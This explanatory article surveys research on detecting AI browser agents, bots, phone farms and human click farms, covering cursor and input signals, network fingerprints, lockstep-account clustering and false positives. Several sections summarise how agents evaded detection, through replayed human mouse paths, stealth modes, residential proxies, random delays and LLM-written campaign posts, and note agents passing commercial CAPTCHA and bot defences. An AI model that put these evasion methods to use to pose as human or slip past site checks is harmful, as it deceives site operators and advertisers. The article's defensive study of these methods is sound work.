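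The new detectors probably caught agents mainly because they were trained on examples of them, which the old detectors lacked. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the original failure to having only two labels, but they accept in a footnote that a two-label detector trained on agents marked as bots would catch them too. The third label is useful because a site may want to treat an agent buying shoes for its owner differently from a bot draining the shop's ad budget.

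### Human-like movement and human-like input

The team also disguised the agents in four ways:

- 150 sessions used curved cursor paths and human-like pauses.
- 300 used paths from a generative adversarial network trained on human recordings.
- 300 added small tremors and human timing to such paths.
- 524 replayed paths recorded from real people, stretched and rotated to end at the right place.

In the replay sessions, the researchers also worked out the agent's actions in advance, so it never paused to compute the next one. The three-label detectors caught all 1,274 disguised sessions.

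When a person uses a mouse, the browser receives many small movements each second as the cursor approaches the ad. The button then stays down for about a tenth of a second, and turning the scroll wheel sends its own events. Playwright bypasses the mouse and instructs the browser to click on an element or move the page, so the browser doesn't receive the events a physical mouse would have sent. An undisguised agent's click lasted under two milliseconds. Replaying a person's path changes where the cursor goes but leaves most of those events missing.

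Movement and input can therefore come from different sources:

| What decides the movement | What delivers the input | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| A person | A finger or a physical mouse | Genuine in both respects, including on a click farm |
| An agent | Browser-control software | Caught by detectors trained on agents |
| A person's recorded path, replayed | Browser-control software | Also caught, in all 524 sessions |
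| An agent | The operating system or a hardware device | Not tested |

The models described in the previous section, which learn from recordings of people, would at best fill the first column of this table. A site that inspects the input could still catch them.

Choudhary and colleagues tried all 9,401 combinations of up to five out of 17 behavioural measurements and found that two could be enough to catch every agent. One such pair was how often mouse movements are recorded and how much the lengths of clicks vary. The team had expected to need the agents' rhythm of pausing while the model decides what to do and then acting in a burst, but detection worked without it. The detector recognises the software that drives the browser, so it would probably react similarly to an old-fashioned script that used the same software.

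### How far the Munich result reaches

The study covers one AI model and one way of controlling a browser. Choudhary and colleagues expect other programs that use Chrome's built-in control channel to leave similar gaps, but they know of no study that has measured this. They also expect that agents whose input comes from the operating system or hardware would probably evade their detector. This limitation is serious because some commercial agents already operate the whole computer, not just the browser.

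The use of simulated bots matters more for telling people from bots than for catching agents. The three-label SAINT detector still mislabelled about 1.5% of the people as bots, since it never wrongly used the label "agent". At that rate, a site with a million human visits would mislabel about 15,000 of them. The true figure could be higher or lower, depending on how closely real bots resemble the simulated ones.

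The human recordings are a bigger worry. People solving CAPTCHAs didn't type or scroll, while the agents did both, so a detector could have learned to tell the tasks apart. The researchers removed every measurement linked to the task to check this, and the detectors still caught all the agents. But the check doesn't correct for a difference in recording methods. The human data came from another project, which had sampled the mouse at a fixed rate, whereas the agents' sessions were logs of browser events. Some of the perfect score may reflect that difference.

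The undisguised sessions are also a weaker test than they seem, because the detectors had trained on about 70% of them. The disguised sessions are better evidence. The detector caught all 524 replayed sessions. If it missed 0.6% of such sessions on average, it would have had only about a 4% chance of doing that, so its true miss rate for that disguise is probably below 0.6%.

### What this means for phone farms

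Most of the evidence that the Munich detectors used is unavailable on phones. People tap a touchscreen without first moving a cursor and scroll without a wheel, so the absence of mouse events is normal.

A platform can look for similar gaps in touch input, such as the near-instant taps that Zhu and colleagues recorded from agents. A phone farm that sends taps by software might leave the same trace, even if its swipes look human. An app that can read the motion sensors might also detect that a phone in a rack stays still while its screen registers taps, but a real user's phone can lie still on a table too.

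This approach might catch some schemes that a check on movement would miss. In Android.Phantom's remote-control mode, a person may choose where to tap on a hijacked phone, but the malware delivers the tap. On a click farm where workers tap the phones by hand, an input check finds nothing because the input is human. No published test of these detectors on a working phone farm has turned up, so how much they would catch there is unknown.

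### Page actions, browser details and network traces

Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), at the University of California, Davis, focused on what visitors do on a page. For *FP-Agent*, they built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and posted in a forum. They ran seven commercial and open-source agents 1,000 times each and had 56 students do the same tasks.

The agents moved the mouse only at the moment of clicking, so the cursor jumped straight to its target. Three agents pasted their text, one normally filled in fields without pressing any keys, and three typed letter by letter, with an average of 1 to 10 milliseconds between keys. People typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed the next key before releasing the last. One agent reported that it was running on a Mac but used the Windows shortcut for pasting.

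Wang and colleagues' detector had to identify which of the seven agents, or a person, was visiting. They measured success with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the detector finds most visits of each kind and is usually right when it names the visitor. The detector scored 0.999 using page actions, compared with 0.82 using browser details alone.

Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, got similar results with newer systems, including agents driven by GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They ran six agents 30 times each on seven test pages and compared them with 30 people and three web crawlers, which are programs that copy pages in bulk. One page had a button that appeared only when the cursor passed over a panel, and only two of the agents ever clicked it. A detector using page actions identified every agent and person correctly.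 The agents built by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were nearly indistinguishable by network traces, but the detector could tell them apart by mouse movements and keystrokes.

The perfect score may overstate how well the detector would work in practice. Four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the detector could use that clue because its inputs included which pages a visitor had opened. Ordinary websites have no fixed list of pages to complete, so the clue wouldn't be available there. The human sample was also small. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of people would still have about a one-in-five chance of making no mistakes on 30 volunteers.

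Network traces can reveal an agent before it does anything on the page. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, its first message lists the encryption methods it supports, and different programs send different lists. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) tests detection using this message, the visitor's address and the browser's details, but not behaviour. The dataset contains 1,383 visits from six agents, older automation tools and people. The human visits all came from the researchers' two Linux machines.

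| Evidence used | Fayolle and colleagues (accuracy) | Kang and colleagues (accuracy) | Wang and colleagues (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | 59.6% | – | – |
| Set-up of the connection | 45.4% | 76.7% | – |
| Browser details | 93.1% | – | 0.82 |
| Page actions | – | 100% | 0.999 |
| Everything the study collected | 99.3% | 100% | 1.00 |

These scores measure how well a detector tells many kinds of visitor apart, which is harder than separating agents from people. A detector that mistakes one agent for another has still correctly identified it as an agent.

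Fayolle and colleagues found that agents running in a company's data centre were the easiest to recognise. One sent an opening message that no other visitor sent, which was enough to identify it. Agents running on the user's own machine shared the user's address and often sent the same opening message as the user's Chrome. To recognise these, the detector relied mainly on browser details, such as which permissions the browser grants. Two of the cloud agents used residential proxies, which hide the data centre, and each agent's visits came from more than 30 different networks.

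Several agents offered a stealth mode, which often made them easier to detect. One mode changed the browser's label so that it contradicted other details. Another routed its visits through data-centre IP addresses with a bad reputation, although the same company's normal mode used home IP addresses.

### What happens when the agent or the task changes

Most of these results come from tests in which the detector was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks. When Wang and colleagues trained on two of their three tasks and tested on the third, the F1 score for page actions fell from 0.999 to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser details raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

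That recovery probably overstates how well detectors would work outside the study. The local agents ran on the researchers' few computers, and the students used their own, so browser details partly identified the machine. If customers ran the same agents at home, each agent would show its owner's screen size and fonts. Wang and colleagues say that the lack of overlap between agents and students in their data doesn't mean there would be none in practice.

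Neither their study nor the one by Kang and colleagues tested whether a detector could identify an agent it had never seen. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Known By Their Actions*, but they assumed the visitor was already known to be an agent and asked which AI model was driving it. They had 14 models carry out the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, and recorded clicks, scrolls, keystrokes and the time between them. The F1 score for the best-identified model was 0.96, compared with about 0.07 for guessing.

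A detector trained on the models using one browser-control program did little better than guessing when they used another, but training on both programs brought the score back up to between 0.74 and 0.81. As in the Munich study, much of what looks like an agent's behaviour comes from the software that connects the model to the page.

The detector had difficulty recognising that a model was new to it. Lugoloobi and colleagues left one model out of the training data at a time and measured how well the detector separated it from the known ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most models scored above 0.6 and the best reached 0.84. But the model that the detector identified most easily after training on it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks when it was left out.

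Small changes to a known agent also hurt detection until the detector was retrained. Adding random delays between actions sharply lowered its scores because it relied heavily on timing. After training on delayed recordings, it switched to other clues, such as where the agent clicked, and recovered most of its accuracy. Telling the agents to follow a fixed browsing procedure had a similar effect. On one set of shopping tasks, this cut the F1 score from 0.92 to 0.44, and retraining raised it to 0.96.

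Retraining a detector takes seconds, according to Lugoloobi and colleagues, but it requires labelled recordings of the new software. A fraudster who changes software can keep the advantage until someone collects those recordings. Ordinary updates cause the same problem, and Fayolle and colleagues saw several agents change noticeably during a four-month study.

Fake clicks also give detectors little to analyse. In the 14-model test, the average F1 score was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. Wang and colleagues' detector needed about a minute of activity to perform best with browser details, and about three minutes without them. A visitor who opens the recipe site, scrolls once and clicks on an ad may produce fewer than ten events. Telling an agent from a person should take fewer events than picking out one model from 14, but the perfect scores come from visits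 much longer than a fraudster needs.

### Why commercial tools did so much worse

On 29 October 2026 Resemble AI, a company that sells detection software, announced that six widely used bot detectors had caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents built to hide their automation in its tests, while its own new model, RAD-S1, caught at least 98.8%. Rijo (2026) points out in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* that the company named the six tools and broke down the results by type of disguise, but did not publish the number of sessions, the agents it used or how often its model mistakes a person for an agent.

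Without that last number, nobody can tell how good 98.8% is. Choudhary and colleagues found that a detector given only one measurement, the straightness of the cursor's path, caught every agent. It did so by calling every visitor an agent, and two-thirds of its flags were wrong. RAD-S1 is unlikely to be that bad, but even a small error rate would matter. Suppose that 1,000 of a site's 100,000 visits come from agents and that the model catches 988 of them. If it also flagged 1% of the 99,000 human visits, or 990, the share of its flags that were right would be

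988 / (988 + 990) = 50%.

With an error rate of 0.1%, the share would be 91%.

Resemble has an interest in other companies' tools doing badly, and it chose the test. The low figures are still believable, because independent researchers also got agents past commercial defences. When Wang and colleagues enabled Cloudflare's free controls against AI bots, six of their seven agents completed every task. Cloudflare blocked only Manus, which it lists as a known bot and probably recognised because Manus identifies itself. In the study by Fayolle and colleagues, two agents running on the user's own computer passed every defence, including reCAPTCHA v3, Turnstile and a combination of several tools.

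That last study helps most to explain the gap, because the visits that passed the commercial defences came from the same experiment in which the researchers' own detector reached 99.3% accuracy. The agents left enough evidence to identify them, at least in that setting. The researchers had trained their detector on examples of these particular agents, but the commercial products may not have been trained on them. An agent that was new to a product would be in the same position as Claude in the Munich study, where the detectors had been trained only on people and bots.

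The commercial products also have a different purpose from laboratory detectors, which only label visitors. Websites use them to decide whether to turn visitors away, so operators tend to act only when a score is high. The simple network in the Munich test gave agents an average bot score of 0.63. It caught 61% of them with a cut-off of 0.5, and would have caught fewer with a cautious cut-off of 0.9. Some products also have other targets, such as Cloudflare's free controls, which mainly target programs that collect text for AI companies. Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes a separate system, Precursor, that continuously watches behaviour on the page to find bots that network checks miss. Wang and colleagues did not test Precursor.

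The choice of bots in a test can change a detector's score just as much. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, another vendor's test, used equal numbers of simple scripts, browser-automation tools and AI agents, all filling in a review form. A product that caught every script, half of the automation tools and no agents would score 50% on that mix but zero on Resemble's disguised agents.

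RAD-S1 probably does better than the older tools partly because it uses the kinds of evidence that worked in the university studies: cursor movement, typing rhythm and actions on the page. *Resemble AI launches tool to spot agents on websites* (Sugue, 2026) reports that it sorts sessions into people, AI agents and bots, much as the Munich detectors did. Resemble also knew which disguises it would test. If any of them were in the training data, the 98.8% figure measures how well the model recognises familiar disguises, and a new one could lower the figure, as new control software did in the 14-model study.

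Ad networks can wait for examples of a new agent's behavior more easily than login pages can, because a login page has to decide at once whether to let a visitor in. If an ad network has logged mouse and touch events, it can train a detector on a newly discovered agent, rescore last month's clicks and refund the advertisers.

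## Can platforms catch click farms staffed by real people?

An input check looks for software controlling the mouse or touchscreen, but human click-farm workers tap the screen themselves. Suppose the owner of the shoe shop pays a farm for 1,000 likes on the shop's Facebook page. A worker opens the page on a real phone, often over an ordinary mobile connection, and taps the like button with her thumb. A customer who loves the shoes does the same, and Facebook receives the same data from both because they differ only in their reason for tapping, which phones don't record.

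A farm can't survive by selling one like per account, though. It has to sell likes from the same accounts repeatedly, to unrelated customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) calls this the spammers' critical weakness, because accounts are hard to obtain and a few of them have to like many pages. Buyers also typically want a set number of likes within a set number of days, which pushes the accounts to act at similar times (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014, *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*).

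Hired workers also have little reason to make each account distinctive. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, a study of campaigns that pose as grassroots movements, found very similar patterns on several continents. It attributes them to paid participants putting in less effort than believers would. A platform can't tell from one tap whether the user was paid, but it can look for these patterns across a group of accounts.

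### How to find accounts that work together

**Lockstep behaviour** means many accounts acting on the same targets at nearly the same times. Detecting it takes four steps:

1. Record every like as a link between an account and a page, with the time.
2. Look for matches, meaning two accounts that liked the same page within, say, an hour of each other.
3. Score each pair of accounts by dividing their matches by the number of different likes they made between them. Two accounts with 20 likes each and ten matches score 10 / (20 + 20 − 10) = 0.33.
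4. Connect every pair whose score is above a cut-off, and extract the clusters that form. Two accounts can end up in one cluster because both overlap with a third.

Overlap is strong evidence because chance produces so little of it. Suppose a network has 100,000 pages and two accounts each like 20 of them at random. The number they share is on average

100,000 × (20 / 100,000)² = 0.004.

Only about one pair of accounts in 250 would share even a single page, and the probability of sharing ten is roughly 1 in 10³³. A billion accounts form about 5 × 10¹⁷ pairs, so chance alone would practically never produce a pair that shared ten.

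Real people don't choose pages at random, however. Suppose that half of all accounts like each of ten very popular pages, and that everyone spreads their other likes thinly. Two strangers then share 10 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5 pages on average, over 600 times as many as before. A detector therefore has to give less weight to popular pages, which it can do with the likelihood ratios from earlier. If two accounts always do the same jobs, the second is certain to like whatever the first likes, while an unrelated account likes a page only as often as the public does. Sharing a page that half the public likes therefore multiplies the odds of a common operator by 2, while sharing one that 20 people in 100,000 like multiplies them by 5,000.

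Shared taste can also explain a lot of overlap, since two fans of the same local band probably like the same bars and record shops. Timing helps distinguish shared taste from coordination. If two fans each like a page at a random moment in the same year, their likes fall within an hour of each other about once in 4,400 times. Ten such matches are hard to explain by taste alone, though a festival that announces its line-up can send thousands of fans to the same ten pages in one evening. Platforms mistake fewer real fans for click-farm workers by acting only on large clusters of accounts that keep matching.

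### What Facebook's systems caught

By 2013, Facebook was using a system called CopyCatch to look for groups of accounts that had liked the same set of pages. Each page had its own time window, so a farm could not avoid detection by waiting between jobs. Facebook kept the actual thresholds secret, but Beutel and colleagues give an example of 20 accounts, five pages and a one-week window.

Suppose a farm has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers who each want 1,000 likes. Under those limits it could use all its accounts on four pages, but only 19 of them on each of the other 96. That delivers

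4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes

out of the 100,000 it sold. Each of the 96 pages could then gain fewer than 20 likes a week. The calculation assumes a farm that uses as many accounts as possible on each page in turn. A cleverer farm could do better, and in 2013 the best possible strategy was an unsolved problem in mathematics.

To check for mistakes, Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters and found deceit in all of them. Seventeen came from real users' accounts that had been hijacked, mostly through malicious browser extensions, and five came from fake accounts. Beutel and colleagues don't say whether people or scripts ran those five, so this is good evidence that the method catches hijackers but very little evidence about whether it catches hired workers.

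Cao and colleagues' SynchroTrap system applied the same principle more widely, to Facebook logins, photo uploads, app installations and page likes, and to Instagram follows. It could also match accounts by IP address. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's other defences had caught only about 253,000 of those accounts. In the page-like campaigns, 730,000 accounts made 357 million likes that month, about 490 each.

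Facebook's security staff checked samples of the accounts SynchroTrap flagged and confirmed that more than 99% were malicious. That figure is precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious. Nobody could measure recall, the share of all malicious accounts that SynchroTrap flagged, because nobody had a full list of them. Facebook also ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid punishing innocent users, so SynchroTrap would have missed a smaller farm however obvious its behaviour.

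### The farm that Facebook missed

Researchers can collect known fake likes by buying them. For *Paying for Likes?* (2014), De Cristofaro, Friedman and colleagues created 13 honeypots, empty Facebook pages set up only to attract fake likes. Each page's description read "This is not a real page, so please do not like it." They promoted five pages through Facebook ads and ordered likes for the other eight from four farms. The researchers paid in advance, but two of the orders never arrived.

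Three of the four farms studied in *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (Ikram, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2017) delivered likes in bursts, often within two hours. The fourth, BoostLikes, charged the most, at $190 for 1,000 likes from American accounts, and delivered 621 of them at a steady pace over 15 days. Its accounts were closely connected to one another, and those with public friend lists had a median of 850 friends. The researchers suspected that people operated these accounts.

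| | BoostLikes | The other three farms |
|---|---|---|
| Likes delivered | 621 | 3,832 |
| Accounts closed a month later | 1 | 73 |
| Median number of pages each account liked | 63 | 1,200 to 1,800 |

Ordinary Facebook users liked a median of 34 pages, so the BoostLikes accounts looked much more normal than the others.

Ikram and colleagues then tested a clustering method similar to Facebook's on the accounts from each farm, mixed with ordinary ones. For the three cruder farms, between 86% and 98% of the accounts it flagged were fake. For BoostLikes the figure was 47%, because the method caught all 523 farm accounts but also flagged 588 ordinary ones. The farm's accounts had liked hugely popular pages such as "SpongeBob SquarePants", which connected them to the ordinary accounts. This was a harsher test than Facebook's systems faced, because the researchers did not have the times of the likes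 and set the method to split all the accounts into exactly two groups.

The accounts' posts were a more reliable way to identify them. Farm accounts wrote posts with 43% fewer words, used a more limited vocabulary and mostly shared other people's material. A detector trained on these differences caught at least 93% of the farm accounts, and at least 99% of the accounts it flagged were from farms.

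The pages promoted through Facebook's ads attracted 1,769 likes, mostly from accounts that had each liked hundreds of other pages. Ikram and colleagues suspect that farm accounts click on ordinary ads to make their activity look more varied. If so, a page owner can end up with farm likes without buying any.

### How farms respond, and what it costs them

Slow delivery, as at BoostLikes, weakens the timing signal, and it may have become more common. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought engagement on seven platforms in autumn 2025 and received 76.5% of it within three days, compared with about 96% a year earlier. They interpret the slower delivery as a sign that platforms are catching more. Sellers might also be pacing themselves. Both could be true, since a seller has no reason to slow down unless fast delivery gets accounts deleted.

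Click-farm workers can hide paid jobs among ordinary-looking activity, such as liking popular pages. But the extra activity takes working time, and too much of it looks suspicious. An account that likes 1,500 pages stands out when the median account likes 34.

Farms can also rotate accounts, so that the same ones don't keep working together. Suppose a farm uses the same 1,000 accounts for 100 jobs of 1,000 likes each. Any two of its accounts then share 100 pages. If it draws each job at random from 10,000 accounts, each account does about ten jobs, and two accounts share on average

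100 × (1,000 / 10,000)² = 1 page.

No single pair of accounts looks suspicious any longer, but the group still does, because its pairs share an average of one page, 250 times the 0.004 expected by chance. The farm also needs ten times as many accounts. At 26 cents for each US phone verification, that raises the verification cost from $2.60 to $26 per thousand likes, above the list price of $10 to $25.

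Cao and colleagues show mathematically that SynchroTrap limits how many accounts can act on one target undetected, however many the attacker owns. The limit isn't much use in practice, because their formula allows about 10⁴⁹ accounts with the one-hour matching window and one-week period they give as examples. Instead, the cost of accounts and the customer's deadline restrain a patient farm.

Newer detectors use more kinds of evidence, because a farm that varies one thing often repeats another. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) combines timing with shared wording, hashtags, links and account details. It also treats activity repeated over a long period as a sign of coordination, which helps against slow farms. A single measure can mislead. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026),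 the Telegram channel that repeated itself most on most events also had the lowest coordination score of any Telegram source. It posted in Russian and could hardly share any phrases with the English-language channels it was compared with, so the low score doesn't show that it was uncoordinated.

### What AI adds

A like has no wording, so AI can do little more than vary when accounts act and what else they do, and a simple random schedule can already do much of that. But a worker who has to post 200 comments a day will repeat herself, and detectors look for repetition. A language model can write 200 different comments at almost no extra cost. It can also keep posting as an invented person, as Doublespeed's does, which weakens the clue that gave away the accounts in the honeypot study.

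Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues set up a system in which GPT-4o wrote posts, another service made pictures of the same invented character, and a scheduling tool published everything to fake accounts on all seven platforms. Once set up, the system needed no human work. They calculated that €10 would buy thousands of AI images or hundreds of short videos.

The best measurement of how AI text affects group detection comes from Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected a million real messages from 195 channels about the conflicts in Gaza and Iran. They then added campaigns of 5 to 20 fake channels, in which a language model wrote posts about invented events, so they knew which channels were fake. They scored each detector on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing.

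| What the detector looks for | Score on a crude campaign | Score on a varied campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 when channels copy and paste | 0.36 to 0.53 when each rewords |
| Close timing | 0.95 to 0.97 when they post together | 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread out |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87 to 0.94 with one vague post a day |

The detector in the last row uses a model that converts each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. It found every campaign that posted often, including those with half their channels in Russian and half in English. Rewording and translation are therefore not enough to hide a campaign that posts often.

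The detector was less useful against the quiet campaigns, although its scores of 0.87 and 0.94 sound good. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest case, the detector also had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. With ten fake and 195 real channels, that means eight correct flags and about 32 wrong ones. Most of the wrong flags fell on channels that relay the same news sources and so resemble one another.

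Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram where AI models ran the ordinary channels too. Every detector failed there because the ordinary channels' posts were about 40 times as similar to one another as posts on real channels are. That similarity may be a defect of the simulation. The result also suggests that group detection will get harder as more genuine users let the same few models write for them, though nobody has shown this on a real platform.

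These experiments show what AI could do, but there is less evidence of what operators actually do. Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts, compared older fake accounts with ones from 2024 and 2025 for the report by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. The newer accounts interacted less with one another and more with real users, and posted short comments that fitted the conversation under the posts of journalists and influencers. In a discussion of Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025, Cyabra classed 22% of 3,622 profiles as fake, but it had no independent list to check this against. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that still relied on copied text and concentrated reposting, so many operators evidently still work without AI.

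### Combining weak evidence about many messages

AI-written text can help reveal artificial campaigns. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* on 25 November, describes a method that uses detectors to judge whether each message is AI-written, then combines the results by user, period and topic to find small campaigns that no single message would reveal. Grimme tested it by mixing messages written by a GPT model into streams of real ones. RoBERTa, a language model that can be trained to classify text, performed best of the detectors tested, and the combined method recovered clear patterns from the planted campaigns.

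Combining results helps for the same reason that 50 sessions from one account are more informative than one. The benefit again shrinks if the mistakes aren't independent, for example if the detector keeps misjudging someone who writes very formal English.

On posts about the 2024 US presidential election, Grimme found increasing amounts of AI-generated content and of coordinated activity across users, periods and emerging topics. The test used planted messages whose labels were known for certain, which avoids the mislabelling that affects detectors trained on a platform's own past decisions. The election posts had no such labels, so the estimated rise depends on the detector working as well on them as it did in the test. Because the method finds AI-written campaigns, which only partly overlap with paid ones, it may flag a genuine supporter who uses AI to polish every post and would miss a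 click-farm worker who types her own comments.

### Buying fakes to see what survives

The purchase experiment by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, the sixth in a series that began in 2019, is the closest thing to a regular outside audit. The researchers checked the engagement four weeks after buying it and the fake accounts after five weeks.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still there |
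|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |

The report gives two figures for TikTok's remaining engagement, 83% in its text and 68% in its table. Platforms removed an average of 50.4% of accounts, up from 13% in 2024 and the highest rate in the series. This average weights every platform equally, so VKontakte and X raise it a lot. Platforms often left an account's likes in place after deleting the account, and Bluesky left all of them.

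The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to each platform. Five days later, no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. Facebook removed the largest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%.

The experiment doesn't show how well platforms catch human workers. The researchers describe the accounts as bots, but the ten sellers they bought from don't disclose whether people or software do the clicking. Judging by BoostLikes, farms with human workers would do better than these averages, but that comparison rests on one farm in 2014. Outsiders also see only the public counter. A platform might display a fake like but ignore it when ranking posts, in which case the buyer gets less than the table suggests.

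### Why a removal count is not a catch rate

Platforms prefer to publish how much they remove. TikTok said it had removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, which Antipov (2026), in *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (roughly, "A million banned bots a day, and no use"), works out at about 960,000 a day. The share caught is

fake accounts removed ÷ all fake accounts,

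and TikTok published only the top half. If fraudsters had created 100 million accounts, 86 million removals would be 86% of them. If they had created 860 million, it would be 10%. The count can even rise while protection gets worse. If fraudsters doubled their output from 100 to 200 million accounts and the platform's catch fell from 86% to 60%, removals would increase from 86 to 120 million.

TikTok's 86 million removals and the 4% in the purchase experiment are compatible because they describe different accounts. The removal total consists largely of crude accounts that the platform can delete soon after their creation. The purchase experiment leaves these out, because sellers can deliver fake likes only from accounts that have survived so far. Advertisers and voters have more reason to care about the surviving accounts.

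Accounts also differ greatly in reach. Antipov cites a network in Kazakhstan that TikTok reported, in which six accounts had almost 493,000 followers between them. Removing the network added only six to a count of millions of removed accounts. He argues that platforms should instead report how many people saw a network's posts, how long it ran before anyone noticed, and whether its operators came back.

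TikTok was the only platform that agreed to discuss the results with Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, and it cited the experiment as evidence that it was removing more fake engagement than a year earlier. When the researchers gave TikTok a sample of the posts for which they had bought engagement, it removed the fake activity from those posts but not from the rest.

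## Who is wrongly blocked when filters get stricter?

Removal counts like TikTok's also leave out how many real people a platform removes by mistake. A **false positive** is a real person's activity that a detector wrongly marks as fake. Even an accurate detector can produce many false positives, because real visitors usually far outnumber fake ones.

Suppose a website gets a million sessions, and its detector catches 95% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. The value of a flag then depends on the base rate:

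| | 5% of sessions are fake | 0.5% of sessions are fake |
|---|---|---|
| Fake sessions | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake sessions flagged | 47,500 | 4,750 |
| Real sessions | 950,000 | 995,000 |
| Real sessions flagged | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 32% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. When fakes are ten times rarer, it catches a tenth as many, but it wrongly flags about as many real visitors as before because their number hardly changes. The odds rule from earlier gives the same percentages.

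A low rate of invalid traffic is plausible. PPC Land reports that Integral Ad Science measured it at about 1.2% worldwide in mid-2026. At that rate, 54% of the detector's flags would be correct. The true share of invalid traffic is probably higher, because a company can count only the fakes it recognises. Published estimates differ about tenfold.

A filter's error rate can be higher than the 1% assumed here. The fingerprint check by Venugopalan and colleagues passed 96.8% of real users' traffic, so it would flag about 30,000 of the 950,000 real sessions in the left-hand column.

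A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human visits could be flagging everyone about once in a hundred visits, or flagging one person in a hundred every time. Real detectors are probably closer to the second case, because most of their mistakes come from a visitor's browser, network or habits, which change little between visits.

### Choosing a cut-off

A detector scores each session, and the platform acts on sessions that score above a cut-off it chooses. Lowering the cut-off catches more fakes but also more real people. Suppose the scores of real and fake sessions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one cut-off gives the 95% and 1% above. These curves then determine the results for every other cut-off.

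The table shows four cut-offs for the site with 5,000 fakes in a million sessions, assuming that each missed fake costs $1 and each real visitor turned away costs $5 in lost business.

| Real sessions flagged | Fakes caught | Flags that are right | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (49,750) | 99% | 9% | $248,800 |
| 1% (9,950) | 95% | 32% | $50,000 |
| 0.1% (995) | 81% | 80% | $5,925 |
| 0.01% (about 100) | 60% | 97% | $2,500 |
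| No filter | None | – | $5,000 |

The detector that catches 95% of fakes costs ten times as much as the fraud. Only the most lenient cut-off is better than having no filter, and it lets 2,000 fakes through. A site that accepts some fraud may therefore have made a sensible choice.

The best cut-off also depends on what the site does with the people it flags. If it shows them a puzzle instead of blocking them, and the annoyance costs the site 5 cents each time, the 1% cut-off becomes the cheapest of the four at about $750.

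Ad companies make similar choices. Microsoft's *Traffic quality*, a help page for its ad exchange, explains that the company blocks only some cloud providers' addresses because some international customers use cloud providers as proxies. Microsoft calls this arrangement temporary. According to Google's *Description of Methodology*, Google has historically blocked less than 2% of ad requests outright. It does the rest of its filtering afterwards without telling the visitor, so it can set a stricter cut-off for billing than an online shop can for blocking visitors.

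### Whose visits look wrong

Privacy tools can trigger bot filters when they change what a browser reports. Venugopalan and colleagues tested their bot check on several such tools, using computers, a tablet and a phone. It flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides the user's IP address by relaying traffic through other people's computers, because the time zone the browser reported did not match the location of the IP address the site saw. Bots often show the same mismatch.

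Brave, a browser that alters some of its own fingerprint details, was flagged only rarely, when a user kept cookies between visits and so seemed to have a different amount of memory each time. Safari and two popular ad blockers caused no false positives, because they block tracking scripts without changing the browser's details. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest giving flagged visitors a CAPTCHA and storing the result in a cookie so they don't have to solve it again. They also warn that checking hardware traits nobody can change would catch more bots but make people easier to track.

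VPN users share an IP address with strangers, and so do many people who never chose to. In an example from Cloudflare, an internet provider sends all of an apartment building's traffic through one address, so several neighbours visiting the same site can look like one bot. Providers do this because there are only 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type. Giotsas and Fayed explain in *One IP address, many users* that North America and Europe received the largest blocks of addresses decades ago, so providers in Africa and in South and Southeast Asia now put far more customers behind each address.

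Many sites limit how many requests one IP address can make. Suppose the limit is 60 a minute. A family of four making five requests each uses 20. If a mobile carrier has 500 customers behind one address, and 20 of them make five requests each in the same minute, they use 100 and the site cuts them off, although each customer made the same number of requests as each family member.

Giotsas and Fayed, who work for Cloudflare, found that websites using Cloudflare limited these shared addresses three times as often as other addresses. Yet Cloudflare's detector marked an average of 7% of requests from shared addresses as bots, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. The harm came from simpler rules that website owners set themselves, which treat one address as one visitor, and not from bias in the detector. Giotsas and Fayed identified the shared addresses with a model that is 98% accurate,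 and Cloudflare is working with website owners to improve their rules using the model's results.

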